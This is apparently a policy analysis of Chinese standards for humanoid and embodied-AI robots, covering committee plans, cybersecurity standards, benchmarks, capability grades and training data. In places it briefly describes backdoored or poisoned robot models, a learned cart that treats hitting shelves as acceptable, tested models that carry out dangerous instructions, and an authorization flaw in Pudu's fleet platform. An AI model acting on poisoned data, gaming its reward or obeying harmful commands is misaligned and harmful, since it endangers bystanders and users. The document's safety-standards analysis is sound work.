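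The safety work combines active and passive safety. On a humanoid, passive safety would include soft covers, light limbs and joints that can't trap a finger. Active safety would include stopping for a child or declining to hand over a knife. Protection against most failures of learned policies depends on active safety, which is also harder to standardise because a laboratory can measure a cover's thickness more easily than the quality of a model's decisions.

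Yin said the next steps are mandatory safety guidelines and "red-line" standards, an accident database, and a market-entry system based on built-in safety. Such a system could require makers to show that a robot is safe before they sell it. MIIT moved in this direction in December, when it proposed nine mandatory standards.

### MIIT's draft national guide

In August 2026 MIIT issued its own plan, the draft *Guide to Building the National Standards System for the Humanoid Robot Industry (2026 Edition)*. The ministry's science and technology department organised the drafting, according to Securities Times' *MIIT Seeks Comments on the National Guide to Building a Standards System for the Humanoid Robot Industry*. The public could comment from 25 August to 23 September. By early December, MIIT did not seem to have published a final version or the comments it received.

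The draft guide has the same six areas as TC8's system, so the ministry appears to be adopting the committee's plan as national policy. However, the guide's title limits it to the humanoid industry, while TC8's system also covers embodied AI.

The ministry wants at least 100 key standards by 2028, covering testing, key technologies, platforms, applications and safety governance. This looks achievable, since Xinhua reports that more than 100 humanoid standards are already in development or preliminary research in China and abroad. But the total is a poor measure of safety, because the published target doesn't include a separate number for safety standards, and a committee can finish a standard for a connector much sooner than one for recognising hazards.

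The ministry also wants more than 200 companies to promote and implement the standards. China had more than 140 makers of complete humanoids in 2025, and another 116,000 companies registered in the wider field in the first half of 2026, according to an editorial in the business newspaper Yicai. Most of those 116,000 can't be robot makers, but a group of 200 companies could still include every large manufacturer and leave out many small ones. Companies that promote a standard also haven't necessarily had their robots tested.

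The draft defines a humanoid as an AI-driven robot that has a human-like form and abilities and can carry out complex tasks on its own. Yicai welcomes this as a contribution to international standards and as a way to stop companies from calling any machine a humanoid. The definition is awkward for safety purposes. A robot that plays back a dance can injure a child, but it may not count as carrying out complex tasks on its own. An arm on wheels that runs the same VLA as a humanoid may not look human enough to qualify. Because the definition is in a plan, it has no direct effect on either machine, but drafters are likely to copy it into standards that do.

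Xinhua's Chinese report describes the main content as:

- a method for grading what humanoids can do
- unique identifiers for robots, with rules for coding and reading them
- requirements for handling tasks and adapting to the surroundings in industrial settings
- ethical constraints on research and use, and assessments of social impact.

The requirements on adapting to surroundings come closest to addressing a failure of learned policies. Xinhua notes that reflections and dust can disrupt a robot's perception in a factory, and a test with both would check how it handles unfamiliar conditions. But the requirements are for structured and semi-structured industrial environments, so they would not help in a shop or a theme park, where most of the recent growth has been. Xinhua and Yicai mention nothing in the draft about misread or harmful instructions, or about updates, though the area of safety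 governance is broad enough to include them.

Deployment is moving faster than the standards. In June, MIIT and the regulator of state-owned companies started a programme that aims to have humanoids in regular use in typical settings by the end of 2026, and to build the capacity to deploy them at a scale of 10,000 units. The target date for the 100 standards is two years later.

### Makers who write their own limits

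Manufacturers know things about robots that a ministry does not, and a committee without them would probably have missed two problems. Chen Jianyu, the founder of the humanoid company Robotera, told the February meeting that several robots in one batch had walked badly. After a long search, the company found that workers had applied glue poorly while assembling the motors. Peng Zhihui had studied a large number of factory jobs and found that touch was important in nearly 80% of those that people do well and conventional automation does badly. Peng concluded that the lack of a standard approach to touch sensors was holding the industry back.

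Companies normally help write standards elsewhere too, and Agility's part in ISO 25785-1 is one example. Ma reports that Vice-Minister Ke Jixin said in July that standards must not remain on paper. Companies are more likely to use a standard that they helped write.

Makers suffer the consequences themselves if they agree on a bad connector, but a lenient safety limit mainly harms customers and bystanders. Suppose TC8 wanted to cap how often a robot may complete a dangerous task. In the tests by Chang and colleagues, the rate of harm ranged from under 3% to nearly 70% depending on the model. A company whose robots use one of the worse models would have good reason to argue for a high cap, or for leaving the test out. Unitree, whose G1 reportedly kicked the boy in Xinjiang, may know more about that accident than anyone else, but it also has a commercial interest in any rule on how robots must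 react to children.

Companies can have similar interests in individual standards. Daimon Robotics, which makes touch sensors, helped draft the new national standard on how humanoids perceive their surroundings, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). The company knows the technology well and would gain if the standard required more touch sensing. Companies in a Beijing development zone played a significant role in the same series of standards, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First National Standards for Humanoid Robots Approved for Development* (2025).

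MIIT's chairmanship is only a partial check, because the ministry is also responsible for expanding the industry. SESEC says the members come from government, universities, research institutes and companies, and mentions no consumer groups or insurers. Yin also said that companies adopt a standard willingly when it solves a problem for them, is practical and makes them more efficient. An interface standard can do all of that, but a rule that makes a robot slower or makes it refuse some tasks costs money, and competitors may ignore it if it is voluntary.

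Makers are therefore well suited to writing the standards for components and interfaces. The safety limits they set need more outside scrutiny, for example from laboratories that publish the test results behind each limit. Otherwise the public can't tell whether a committee chose a limit because it prevents injuries or because its members' robots already met it.

### China's part in ISO work

China has so far mostly translated ISO's robot standards, but its officials now want to help write them. Yin told Yang Pengyue that TC8 would help develop international standards and lead work on some of them, to turn "Chinese solutions" into international consensus. The draft guide is more cautious and calls for close study of important international standards and for mutual recognition between Chinese and foreign ones. Yicai argues that a country with 97% of global humanoid shipments should have a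 matching influence on the rules.

The ISO project closest to these ambitions concerns training data. A working group of ISO's robotics committee began work on ISO 26264-1, on general requirements for humanoid robot datasets, on 9 January 2026, according to *Humanoid robot datasets* by DIN, the German standards body. DIN has set up a national group to follow the project. Neither DIN nor ISO names the country that proposed it, so the size of China's role is unclear. TC8's new data group has much the same scope, from collecting data to using it.

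According to ISO, the draft covers a dataset from planning to disposal, including quality, security and privacy. It applies to the data that developers use to train, select and evaluate models for humanoids in industry, services and medicine. Security requirements could make it harder to plant harmful examples in training data, and quality requirements could oblige developers to record details such as which lighting conditions their data includes. ISO still lists the project as an approved work item, an early stage at which the working group has not yet settled a draft.

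## Cybersecurity and AI security requirements

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, is also concerned with poisoned training data. Most of its AI standards so far deal with chatbots and generated content, but it has begun to work on robots. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety from accidents and security against attackers, so a Chinese document on robot "security" may also cover accidents, such as a robot arm crushing a worker.

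### Four kinds of safety

In March 2026 TC260 published *Research on Security Standards for Industrial Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a technical report numbered TC260-TR-004-2026. It is meant to help the committee decide which standards to write, and nobody has to comply with it. The report is about robots in manufacturing and logistics that make some of their own decisions while people supervise. It divides their safety into four kinds:

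| Kind | What can go wrong | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Physical safety | The robot hits or traps someone, or something falls | Force limits, barriers, emergency stops, a limited range of movement |
| Cybersecurity | An attacker feeds in false sensor data, alters commands or plants a backdoor in the model | Encryption, authentication, access control |
| Control robustness | A disturbance or an attack pushes a movement off course | Backup controllers, constant correction from sensor feedback |
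| Cognitive trustworthiness | Contaminated data, poor training or outside manipulation leads to unreasonable behaviour | Explainable decisions, monitoring of inputs and outputs, audits of model versions |

A robot that reaches for the right cup and knocks it over has a control failure, while one that smoothly hands over a cup of cleaning fluid has a cognitive failure. This distinction is useful because the ISO methods have no equivalent of the cognitive category. It is harder to apply to a vision-language-action model (VLA), which uses the same parameters to choose the cup and plan the hand's path, so a laboratory can't test the choice and the movement separately.

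### The risk list

TC260 groups the risks under six headings and gives examples of each:

- Networked control: an attacker alters an arm's path, or disturbs the timing that keeps several machines in step.
- Data: someone steals process settings, such as the temperature curve for moulding a plastic part, or recordings of how employees work.
- Algorithms and models: developers reward a driverless cart for the wrong thing, and it learns that hitting a shelf is an acceptable way round an obstacle.
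- Work alongside people: an arm speeds up for no visible reason and traps a worker against a fixture.
- Poor testing: dust confuses the laser navigation of a whole fleet because nobody tested for it before delivery.
- Faults combined with attacks: an attacker disguises the vibration of a worn gear as normal, so the warning comes too late.

The dust example involves unfamiliar conditions, and the cart example shows that a learned policy can do harm without an attacker. Only the heading on work alongside people is mainly about injuries. Most of the other examples end in broken equipment, stolen secrets or a stopped production line. That may reflect the priorities of factory owners, who lose money in all of these cases. The report gives no accident data for the examples, so readers can't tell how likely each one is.

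### Why fences and stop buttons may react too late

In the section of its report on work alongside people, TC260 notes that existing protection relies on preset electronic fences and emergency stop buttons. It warns that when a robot's own decision produces a sudden dangerous movement, there is a gap of some milliseconds before either takes effect.

The ISO formula for separation distance already includes the robot's reaction time and braking distance, so a delay alone doesn't make a fence useless. The problem is that the arm may move faster than the speed the integrator put into the formula. In the earlier example, an arm moving at 0.5 m/s needed about 0.79 m of separation, and one moving at 1 m/s needed 1.19 m. A fence placed for the lower speed is therefore 40 cm too close if the policy suddenly commands the higher one. The integrator can prevent this by calculating with the arm's highest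 possible speed, or by having a separate controller enforce the lower one.

A stop button is much slower. If a worker needs one second to notice the movement and press the button, an arm moving at 1 m/s travels a metre before it starts to brake. The button can end a continuing danger, but it won't prevent the first blow. A worker who takes parts from the robot's hand can't keep a distance either, so they depend on limits that apply before the movement starts, such as a cap on speed and force.

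TC260's proposed remedy is a standard on interaction. It would adjust each operator's permissions to the situation, require a virtual rehearsal of an operation to predict its risks, and define electronic fences for dangerous operations. The new fences could have the same delay that TC260 criticises in the existing ones. Rehearsal avoids that delay because it takes place before the arm moves, but it works only if the simulation includes the hazard, and a VLA that outputs several chunks of movement a second leaves little time for it.

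### The standards TC260 proposes

The interaction standard is one of eight that the report recommends:

| Proposed standards | What TC260 wants them to cover |
|---|---|
| Basic cybersecurity protection | Device authentication, encrypted communication, detection of intruders, repair of flaws, retirement of old devices |
| Data classification; data security management | Handling of data from collection to destruction |
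| Algorithm security; model security | Explainability, tolerable error, protection when an algorithm fails, correction of biased output |
| Interaction security | Operators' permissions, virtual rehearsal, electronic fences |
| Trustworthiness indicators; algorithm security assessment | Tests under extreme conditions and attack, with graded results |

The algorithm standard could do the most to address the risks of learned policies. TC260 wants assessments during development, deployment and "iteration" (迭代), which would include updates. It also wants an algorithm's decisions to stay within physical limits and follow safety rules. If those rules include keeping sealed cans away from heat, the standard could cover a hazard that a force limit doesn't. It will add little to the ISO methods if the rules cover only speeds and distances. The report leaves the rules and all numerical thresholds to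 future drafters.

TC260 proposes no new standard for measuring safety performance and recommends reusing those for industrial robots and control equipment. This is a weak point because those standards work well for rating how often a relay or sensor fails, but a robot may put a pressurised can on a burner even when every component is working perfectly.

Another concern is that standards covering a robot's decisions may come last. TC260 recommends starting with standards on network and data security, which suits its expertise and is easier to test. A laboratory can check in an afternoon whether a robot encrypts its commands, but deciding whether its model is trustworthy takes much longer, and there is no agreed method.

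### GB/T 45502-2025 for service robots

China already has a voluntary security standard for robots used outside factories, GB/T 45502-2025. It was published on 28 March 2025 and took effect on 1 October that year, according to the reseller listing *GB/T 45502-2025 English PDF* (2025). The standard applies to robots that work in homes or serve the public, and makers of medical and other special robots may use it as a reference. Its definition of personal tasks includes handing people objects, so a humanoid that brings someone a cup would qualify. Two humanoid makers, UBTECH and Leju, helped draft it.

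The standard covers three connected systems, which for a restaurant delivery robot would be the robot itself, the phone or tablet staff use to control it, and the server that manages the fleet. An attacker who takes over the server doesn't need physical access to the robot. VicOne's *From Perception to Action* describes the requirements, which include authentication, encryption, logs and test methods. VicOne sells security products for robots, so it has an interest in stressing the risks, but its description of the standard is specific.

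An annex describes five levels of protection as guidance. Level 1 controls access to the robot's ports and sensitive data. Level 2 adds authentication, and level 3 adds permissions and protection against replay, in which an attacker records a valid command and sends it again. Level 4 adds monitoring and checks on inputs. Level 5, which no maker has to reach, covers attacks that manipulate what the robot perceives, decides or does, so it is the most relevant to the experiments on manipulated models.

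The standard also requires the robot to check that an update is authentic and intact, and to return to the old version if the update fails. These rules are sensible for software, but they don't establish whether a new policy is safe. Extra training can make a model more dangerous, as it did in the tests by Chang and colleagues. A maker could sign such a model and send it to every robot, and because it would install without error, the robots would not return to the old version.

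### A flaw in a fleet platform, and what makers have done

In August 2025, two months before the standard took effect, a security researcher disclosed a flaw in the management platform of Pudu Robotics, a Chinese company whose robots deliver food and other goods in restaurants, hotels, offices and hospitals. According to VicOne, the platform required users to log in but reportedly did not check whether they were authorized to control a particular robot. Anyone with a valid login could see other customers' robots, change their settings, and create, cancel or redirect their tasks. Pudu later fixed the flaw.

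The flaw was an ordinary one that web developers have known about for decades. Exploiting it did not require fooling a camera or poisoning a dataset, and it would work just as well on a robot with the best available model. The robots' own obstacle sensors would presumably still have prevented most collisions, but in a hospital, a delivery to the wrong ward can do harm even without a collision.

The Pudu case also shows why the level of protection matters. According to VicOne's summary, authentication is part of level 2 and permissions are part of level 3. A platform with Pudu's flaw could therefore have had the login checks of level 2 and still let one customer control another customer's robots. A buyer who cites GB/T 45502 in a tender should also specify the level.

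Other makers have started to sell security as a feature. The service-robot maker Yunji has developed a high-security model with the cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin for government offices, power companies and factory sites, People's Daily (2026) reported in June. Each robot has a unique identity, and its owner can trace who gave an instruction, where the robot went and what data it sent. Yunji's chief executive, Li Quanyin, said customers at important sites now ask about these features as well as whether the robot can do the job.

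In February 2026 the testing company SGS confirmed that one series of Dobot's collaborative arms meets all the cybersecurity requirements of ISO 10218-1:2025, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). Chinese standards still follow an older edition that has no such requirements. SGS's check covers only cybersecurity, not how the arms behave around people.

### Embodied AI in TC260's wider plans

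Robots are a small part of TC260's overall plans for AI. Its draft AI security standards system has five parts: basic standards, security management, key technologies, testing, and products and applications. Embodied AI security is one topic under key technologies, alongside others such as agents, alignment and guardrails. According to TC260's report, China had published one mandatory and 12 recommended AI security standards by March 2026. The mandatory one is about labelling AI-generated content. The report also describes the published standards closest to industrial robots, and none of them is specifically about embodied AI.

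The committee's AI Safety Governance Framework sets out the risks behind this plan. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that version 2.0, from September 2025, introduced five risk levels, from low to extremely serious. The level depends on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. By these criteria, a humanoid in a kindergarten should rank as riskier than the same machine in a laboratory. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares version 2.0 to an instruction manual, with measures such as kill switches and a way for developers to restore an earlier model. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw version 2.0 as showing growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control.

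TC260 replaced that version a year later. It worked on the new one with research institutes and companies under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and released it on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has a separate section on embodied AI, with four risks:

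- Perception: attacks on the sensors, but also blocked views and sudden changes of light, can make the robot misjudge its surroundings.
- Physical execution: a model's "hallucinated" decision, a recognition error, a flawed control algorithm or a hardware fault can injure people.
- Interaction: people may mistake a humanlike robot for a person or become dependent on it, and it may be unclear who is responsible for an accident.
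- Group coordination: one robot's failure can spread through a warehouse or a fleet.

Placing attacks and poor lighting under one heading makes sense for testing. A robot that mistakes a hand for a cup does the same damage whatever confused its camera, and a laboratory could use one set of scenes for both causes. The six failures don't capture the risk of group coordination well. The planned global guidelines for industrial embodied AI are also meant to cover several agents working together, according to the Shanghai government's English website.

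Two other parts of the framework matter for robots. The section on models warns that users can remove an open-source model's safeguards, and that nobody can repair all the copies at once. The developer's fix may therefore never reach a home robot that runs its own copy. The section on agents includes the risk that an agent misunderstands its user's intent.

The framework is not binding. In the interview *News 1+1: AI Safety Governance Upgraded Again* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, said it has separate sections on agents and robots because what these systems do can now have physical effects. Wen also described the framework as a yardstick for regulators to use on companies, but it's hard to measure anything against a list of risks. For example, a regulator can ask a maker whether it has considered sudden changes of light, but the description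 of that risk includes no success rate that the robot must reach.

### The mandatory standard for AI agents

A mandatory standard on a related subject is already under way. On 27 June 2026 the Standardization Administration issued a notice of 29 mandatory standard projects (2026). The first is a new standard called "General security requirements for artificial intelligence agent application" (plan 20263116-Q-252). The drafters have 18 months, until late December 2027, to complete it. The Cyberspace Administration is in charge, and TC260 is organising the work. The named drafters are China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and the national computer emergency response centre.

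The project is further along than MIIT's nine proposals for humanoids because the Standardization Administration has already approved it. An agent is, roughly, an AI system that plans a task, such as booking a train or paying a bill, and uses other software to carry it out. Whether the standard will also apply to agents that control robots is undecided. The notice does not give a scope, define an agent or mention robots.

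The way robots work is a good argument for including them in standards for AI agents. The law firm Han Kun (2026) lists an agent among the usual parts of an embodied AI system. The agent breaks down the task, stores information, plans and calls tools, and the robot's body turns the result into movement. The planner that splits "hand me the cup" into four smaller jobs fits this description, just as software that books a train does.

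Other signs suggest a narrower standard. TC260 treats agents and embodied AI as separate topics in both its standards plan and the framework, so it may intend to write a separate standard for robots. No robot maker is among the named drafters. *Cyber Industry Weekly* (2026), a digest from a national research centre for industrial control security, describes the project as filling a gap for agents used in services to the public. That category could include a robot that guides shoppers and gets its plans from a cloud service, but probably not one on a production line.

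The standard will most likely cover some robots unintentionally. Its rules on identity, permissions and misuse could apply to the language model that plans a shop robot's tasks but not to the VLA that moves the robot's hand. They might not apply at all to a competing robot whose VLA takes instructions directly, without a separate planner. The drafters can avoid this by stating whether the standard covers agents that move physical equipment. They have to consult on the text before it is final, so robot companies and the public should get a chance to ask about this.

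### Attackers outside, users inside

The agent standard has no published requirements yet. The other three documents compare with the six failures as follows:

| Failure | TC260's proposals for industry | GB/T 45502-2025 | Governance Framework 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar conditions | Tests under extreme conditions | Nothing specific | Names blocked views and sudden changes of light |
| Misread instruction | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Names misunderstood intent, under agents |
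| Harmful instruction obeyed | Limits on what each operator may do | Keeps out people without permission | Names weak safety training of models |
| Hazard not recognised | Virtual rehearsal of operations | Nothing specific | Names misjudged surroundings |
| Manipulated input or model | Cybersecurity, data and model standards | Authentication, input checks, five levels of protection | Names attacks on sensors, data and models |
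| Changed behaviour after an update | Assessment at each iteration; version audits | Authentic and intact updates; return to the old version | Names the difficulty of repairing open-source models |

Only the middle column covers a finished standard that a laboratory can test against. That standard is strong on one failure, manipulated input or models, and also addresses tampered updates. These rules do much more than the industry's pledges to keep a stranger from taking over a robot, a danger that Pudu's flaw shows is real.

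Cybersecurity starts with checking who may give a robot commands. A robot that only makes this check will accept a dangerous command from its owner. The owner might ask it to put a sealed can on the burner, either out of malice or because the label faces the wall and they don't see the danger. In tests by Sun and colleagues, the models received dangerous instructions through the normal channel, so a password would not have blocked them.

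Security laboratories could close part of this gap without much new equipment. They already test robots' defences with forged commands and altered images. They could also log in as the owner, ask for the can on the burner, and record whether the arm moves.

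## Benchmarks, capability grades and training data

YD/T 6770-2026, China's standard for benchmark tests of embodied AI, took effect on 1 June 2026. It covers setting a robot a task and scoring the result. The MIIT think tank CAICT drafted it with more than 40 other organisations. MIIT issued five more industry standards on humanoids in November. Most of this work concerns what a robot can do, so a good result is usually not evidence that the robot is safe, though a buyer could easily read it that way.

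### How YD/T 6770 tests a robot

According to Guo, the standard specifies how to set up the test environment, build a library of tasks, run the test and compute the metrics. CCTV News says it covers basic abilities, cognitive reasoning and "full-chain closed-loop" ability. The last seems to mean carrying a task through from camera image to finished movement. If the instruction is "hand me the cup", a basic test might check whether the model finds the cup in the image. A reasoning test might check whether it plans to walk to the table first, and a closed-loop test might check whether the cup ends up in the person's hand.

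Laboratories can test in static simulation, dynamic simulation, a real environment or a combination of these. The public accounts don't define the terms, but in a static test the model probably answers questions about a fixed scene, while in a dynamic one its actions change the scene. The type of test can decide the result. Some of the models that Chang and colleagues tested recognised most dangerous instructions when they only had to answer questions, but rarely refused them when they controlled a robot arm. Results can also differ on real hardware, because Morgan and colleagues found that success rates in simulation only loosely predicted those on real robots.

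While writing the standard, CAICT and its partners built the task library, which has more than 10,000 tasks of 300 types from industry, homes, retail and logistics. They also built software that manages the data, generates simulated tasks and computes the metrics automatically. This makes tests easy to repeat, but the software counts only events that someone has defined. If the task is to put a can on a burner, the software will record a success for doing so unless someone has marked that outcome as dangerous.

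The method may spread beyond China. People's Daily reports that work on a matching international standard has begun. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, already lists a 2025 framework for benchmarking embodied AI on its *Embodied AI* page.

### What a success rate leaves out

None of the public accounts of YD/T 6770 mentions a metric for collisions, refusals, unsafe completions or near misses, but they only outline the standard, so the full text may contain one. In Science and Technology Daily's *Landmark Yardstick for Embodied AI Released* (2026), CAICT's Wei Kai says that assessing stability and reliability in complex environments can "provide a safety guarantee" for large-scale deployment. Whether it can depends on which outcomes the laboratory measures.

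| What the robot does | Effect on a plain success rate | What a safety metric would record |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers the cup but knocks a bystander's arm | Success | A collision and its force |
| Passes a knife two centimetres from someone's hand | Success | A near miss |
| Puts a sealed can on a lit burner, as told | Success | An unsafe completion |
| Declines to put the can there | Failure | A correct refusal |

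Averaging hides even more. Suppose a laboratory runs each of the 300 types of task equally often and reports the mean success rate

S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₃₀₀) / 300,

where each s is the success rate on one type. One robot succeeds every time on 299 types, but whenever it has to pour a drink, it pours cleaning fluid. It scores 299/300, or 99.7%. Another robot drops one object in twenty, always harmlessly, and scores 95%. The average puts the robot that poisons people first. A laboratory could avoid this by publishing the result for every type of task and counting harmful failures separately from harmless ones.

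*Embodied Operators and Benchmarking* (2026), a white paper from industry and university researchers in China, argues that a robot's software modules need stability over time, reliability in deployment and "controllable failure behavior" as well as high benchmark accuracy. For example, a module that locates cups could report low confidence in dim light, and the robot could then stop. This wouldn't help a robot decide which instructions to refuse.

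### The national series on test methods

YD/T 6770 covers embodied AI in general. Securities Times reports that work on seven national standards for testing humanoids began on 13 August 2026 in Optics Valley, a technology district of Wuhan. Their subjects include general principles, perception of the surroundings, decision-making and planning, and motion control. These four match parts of the first national standards for humanoids, which include requirements such as 90% success in grasping rigid objects, so the new standards will presumably describe how to test whether robots meet them.

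More than 200 people from several universities and from companies such as Unitree, Xiaomi and Galbot attended the launch. Drafting has only begun, so the committee can still add dangerous instructions to the tests of decision-making. A humanoid could then fail for completing a task it should have refused.

Beijing has a narrower local standard, DB11/T 2520-2026, for testing the visual cognition of general-purpose AI in homes. It has been in force since 1 September. This matters for safety because a robot has to see a child before it can avoid one, but a good result on a visual test doesn't show how the robot will act.

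### The five standards of November 2026

On 16 November, MIIT (2026) published Announcement No. 30, which approves 274 industry standards for sectors from cars to textiles. CNFOL's *MIIT Releases Five Humanoid Robot Standards* (2026) describes the five that TC8 manages. All five took effect on publication and are voluntary.

| Standard | Subject | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| SJ/T 12353-2026 | Training sites | Zones, layout, equipment, data collection, networks and safety protection |
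| SJ/T 12354-2026 | Training data | Handling of data from collection and labelling to destruction |
| SJ/T 12355-2026 | Grades of intelligence | Six levels, L0 to L5, based on four kinds of ability |
| SJ/T 12356-2026 | Electric joints for the torso and legs | Interfaces, performance and test methods |
| SJ/T 12357-2026 | Dexterous hands | Design, testing, evaluation and delivery |

The standards on joints and hands cover hardware and do little to address the failures of learned policies. A shared test for joints may still make humanoids less likely to fall.

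### What moves a robot up a level

The grading standard covers four abilities: perception and cognition, decision-making and learning, execution, and collaboration and interaction. In *Setting Yardsticks and Opening Up Scenarios*, Xiao (2026) writes that autonomy is the main thread running from L0 to L5. A robot therefore moves up mainly by doing more without human help. Neither Xiao nor CNFOL defines the individual levels or explains how the four abilities combine into one grade. A robot at L4 in three abilities and L1 in collaboration and interaction would score 3.25 if the levels were averaged, but L1 if the grade were based on its weakest ability. Grading by the weakest ability would suit a robot that works among people much better.

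The scale comes from a group standard of May 2025, T/CIE 298-2025. The Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics led the work, and UBTECH, Unitree and CAICT took part, according to Li Shaoting's *Industry Fragmentation Creates Demand for a "Common Language"* (2026). That version had the same four kinds of ability but only five levels, L1 to L5. Its logic came partly from the grading of self-driving cars and industrial robots, according to China Daily (2025).

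Two rival scales are also in use or in preparation. Peng Zhihui of AgiBot proposed one in May 2026. Its two lowest levels cover robots that follow rules, repeat automated routines or get help with single skills, and from L3 a robot acts autonomously across a whole setting. The chip designer Arm followed in September with a scale from RL0 to RL5, which links each level to technical needs such as response time, power and safety. An Arm executive told Li Shaoting that robot companies often struggle to explain to customers where their robots' abilities end. Three scales with similar labels could add to the confusion, because one maker's "L3" robot may not match another's.

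More autonomy can make a robot less safe. A robot that asks for confirmation before handing someone a bottle marked with a skull is less autonomous than one that hands it over at once, but it is probably safer. At higher levels of autonomy, people have fewer chances to catch a mistake, so a maker needs stronger evidence that the robot won't make a dangerous one.

China has dealt with this problem for cars by adding a safety standard separate from the automation levels, which identify the kind of system. The mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, will apply from 1 July 2027 to cars at L3, where a driver must be ready to take over, and at L4, where the system handles more by itself. Economic Information Daily's *National Standard on Safety Requirements for L3 and L4 Automated Driving Systems Released* (2026) explains that such a system must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human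 driver. Makers must also tell users what the level means and what the system's limits are. No equivalent safety standard is in force for the humanoid grades.

The grades may soon influence sales. Xiao expects buyers to ask which level a robot has reached in each kind of ability, and tenders, certification and acceptance tests to use the same terms. A shop owner who reads "L4" in a brochure may think of a car approved for the road. A maker seeking to win tenders will also have a reason to remove the pauses and questions that keep its robot at a lower level.

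### Training data and training sites

Standards for training data affect what a robot's control policy learns, so they could prevent some failures that a capability test would only detect after training.

Developers are short of data. CAICT estimates that foundation models for robots need about 10 million hours of real training data, while 100,000 to 1 million hours of high-quality data exist worldwide (ChinaTechNews, *China's data regulator plans standards for embodied AI*, 2026). To fill the gap, China is building training sites where robots perform tasks in realistic settings, often with people operating them, and developers record the results. More than 70 sites are running and another 46 are planned or under construction.

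About 86% of the sites are aimed at manufacturing, although few humanoids work in factories so far. A policy trained on a mock production line may perform poorly in a shop, where the shelves, lighting and customers keep changing. CAICT's *Research Report on Embodied Intelligence Training Sites* (2026), written with two partners, finds that the sites also set up similar tasks, produce less data than planned and record data with too little variety. More hours of data from the same few tasks will do little to prepare robots for unfamiliar conditions.

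The National Data Administration, the government's data regulator, announced a plan for standards on embodied AI data after a meeting on 10 September 2026. The agency will guide local authorities on the work and support companies that invest in data. Ten days earlier, seven companies had asked it for common data standards and public infrastructure. Common formats let companies pool recordings, which would help with the shortage of training data. But one batch of careless or poisoned recordings could then be used to train many makers' robots.

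SJ/T 12354 deals with part of this risk. It covers labelling, quality checks, security, privacy and the tracing of data through each stage, according to CNFOL. If a company discovers a poisoned batch, tracing would let it identify the models trained on it. The training-site standard, SJ/T 12353, links data collection to training and then to checks in simulation and on real robots. It also sets safety protection requirements, which probably concern the people who work at the site.

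The contents of the recordings matter at least as much as their origin. A policy that imitates operators can't learn to stop for a child if no operator ever stopped for one. A data standard could require a minimum share of recordings in which the arm withdraws from a dangerous task, which is the remedy that worked for Chen and colleagues. It could also require scenes in which a person walks into the robot's path. Neither CNFOL nor Xiao mentions such a requirement in SJ/T 12354. A quality check could even make matters worse if it discards every recording of an unfinished task.

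Cities and associations are writing data standards too. The Shanghai AI Industry Association has issued a guide to building training data for embodied AI and drafted a method for evaluating that data. It has also worked with UBTECH and others to draft a standard for grading household datasets. The association's *Drafting Note on Grading Household Datasets for Humanoid Robots* (2025) lists cleaning, cooking, home care and looking after pets as uses, and justifies the standard by arguing that data quality determines how fast robots reach the market. That is a fair reason for an industry body to give, but robots will also learn from recordings made in kitchens and sickrooms how to act near boiling water and medicine, so someone needs to check that the recordings show safe behaviour.

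### Training for the test, and rare events

Makers can raise a score without making a better robot. On the LIBERO benchmark, high scores fell sharply when Fei and colleagues moved the camera. The same could happen with YD/T 6770 if companies learn the task library and copy its scenes at their training sites. The library's size makes this harder. Laboratories could also use the task-generation software to create new tasks just before each test, but they would have to keep those tasks secret until the test ended.

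The *Work Plan Template for Real-Site Training of Humanoid Robots* (2026), on the Beijing government's website, gives a sample task from a battery factory. A robot plugs in and removes test connectors that carry several hundred volts, a job that puts workers at risk from electric arcs. The sample targets are a success rate of at least 99% and a time of at most 15 seconds per operation.

At that pace a robot performs 240 operations an hour, so a 99% success rate allows 2.4 failures an hour, or about 19 in an eight-hour shift. The ten robots in the sample plan would have about 190. Most of these failures would probably be plugs that don't fit at the first attempt, and a few might cause an arc, but the factory can't tell how many from the success rate. A laboratory could confirm the 99% fairly well with 1,000 trials and still never see an arc that happens once in 10,000 operations, so a claim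 about failures that rare needs a different kind of proof.

### The case for comparable tests first

The drafters have good reasons to begin with capability. Wei says that changing one component or moving to a new setting can make a robot fail, and that buyers can't tell real ability from a stunt. He told Guo he also worries that bad products will drive out good ones. AgiBot's Zhu Jie adds that a common test lets companies compare robots built on different technical approaches. E Lei, who helped draft the national standards at the Beijing centre, told Beijing Daily that companies use different methods to count the parcels a robot sorts in an hour, so nobody can compare their figures. Nobody could compare figures for injuries or near misses either if every company chose its own scenes and definitions.

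Safety research also supports the drafters, because a harm rate means little without a measure of skill. A laboratory that counted only harm would have rated Qwen3-VL-235B the safest of the six models listed earlier, because that model failed at nearly everything. Chen and colleagues avoided this mistake by pairing every dangerous task with a similar safe one.

Those pairs are also the best argument against leaving safety for later. A laboratory that already has the robot, the scene and the scoring software can run the dangerous version of a task on the same day as the safe one. If CAICT added one dangerous counterpart for each of its 300 task types, the library would grow by about 3%, and a buyer could see how often a robot completes tasks it should refuse.

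## Identity numbers, records and responsibility after an accident

Even a robot that does well in a laboratory can injure someone in use, and investigators then have to find out which machine it was, what software it was running and who controlled it. China's main step so far is a standard from May 2026 that gives every humanoid a permanent identity code. The code makes a robot easy to identify, but none of the press reports on the standard mentions a duty to record what someone told the robot to do or what its model did next.

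### From a pledge to a register

TC8 began with an initiative, released on 28 February, that invited cooperation on a management system for robot identities, CCTV News reported. An innovation centre in Wuhan prepared a pilot with 29-character codes but planned to wait for national standards before issuing official numbers, according to humanoid.guide's *Hubei Innovation Center launches humanoid robot ID numbers pilot*.

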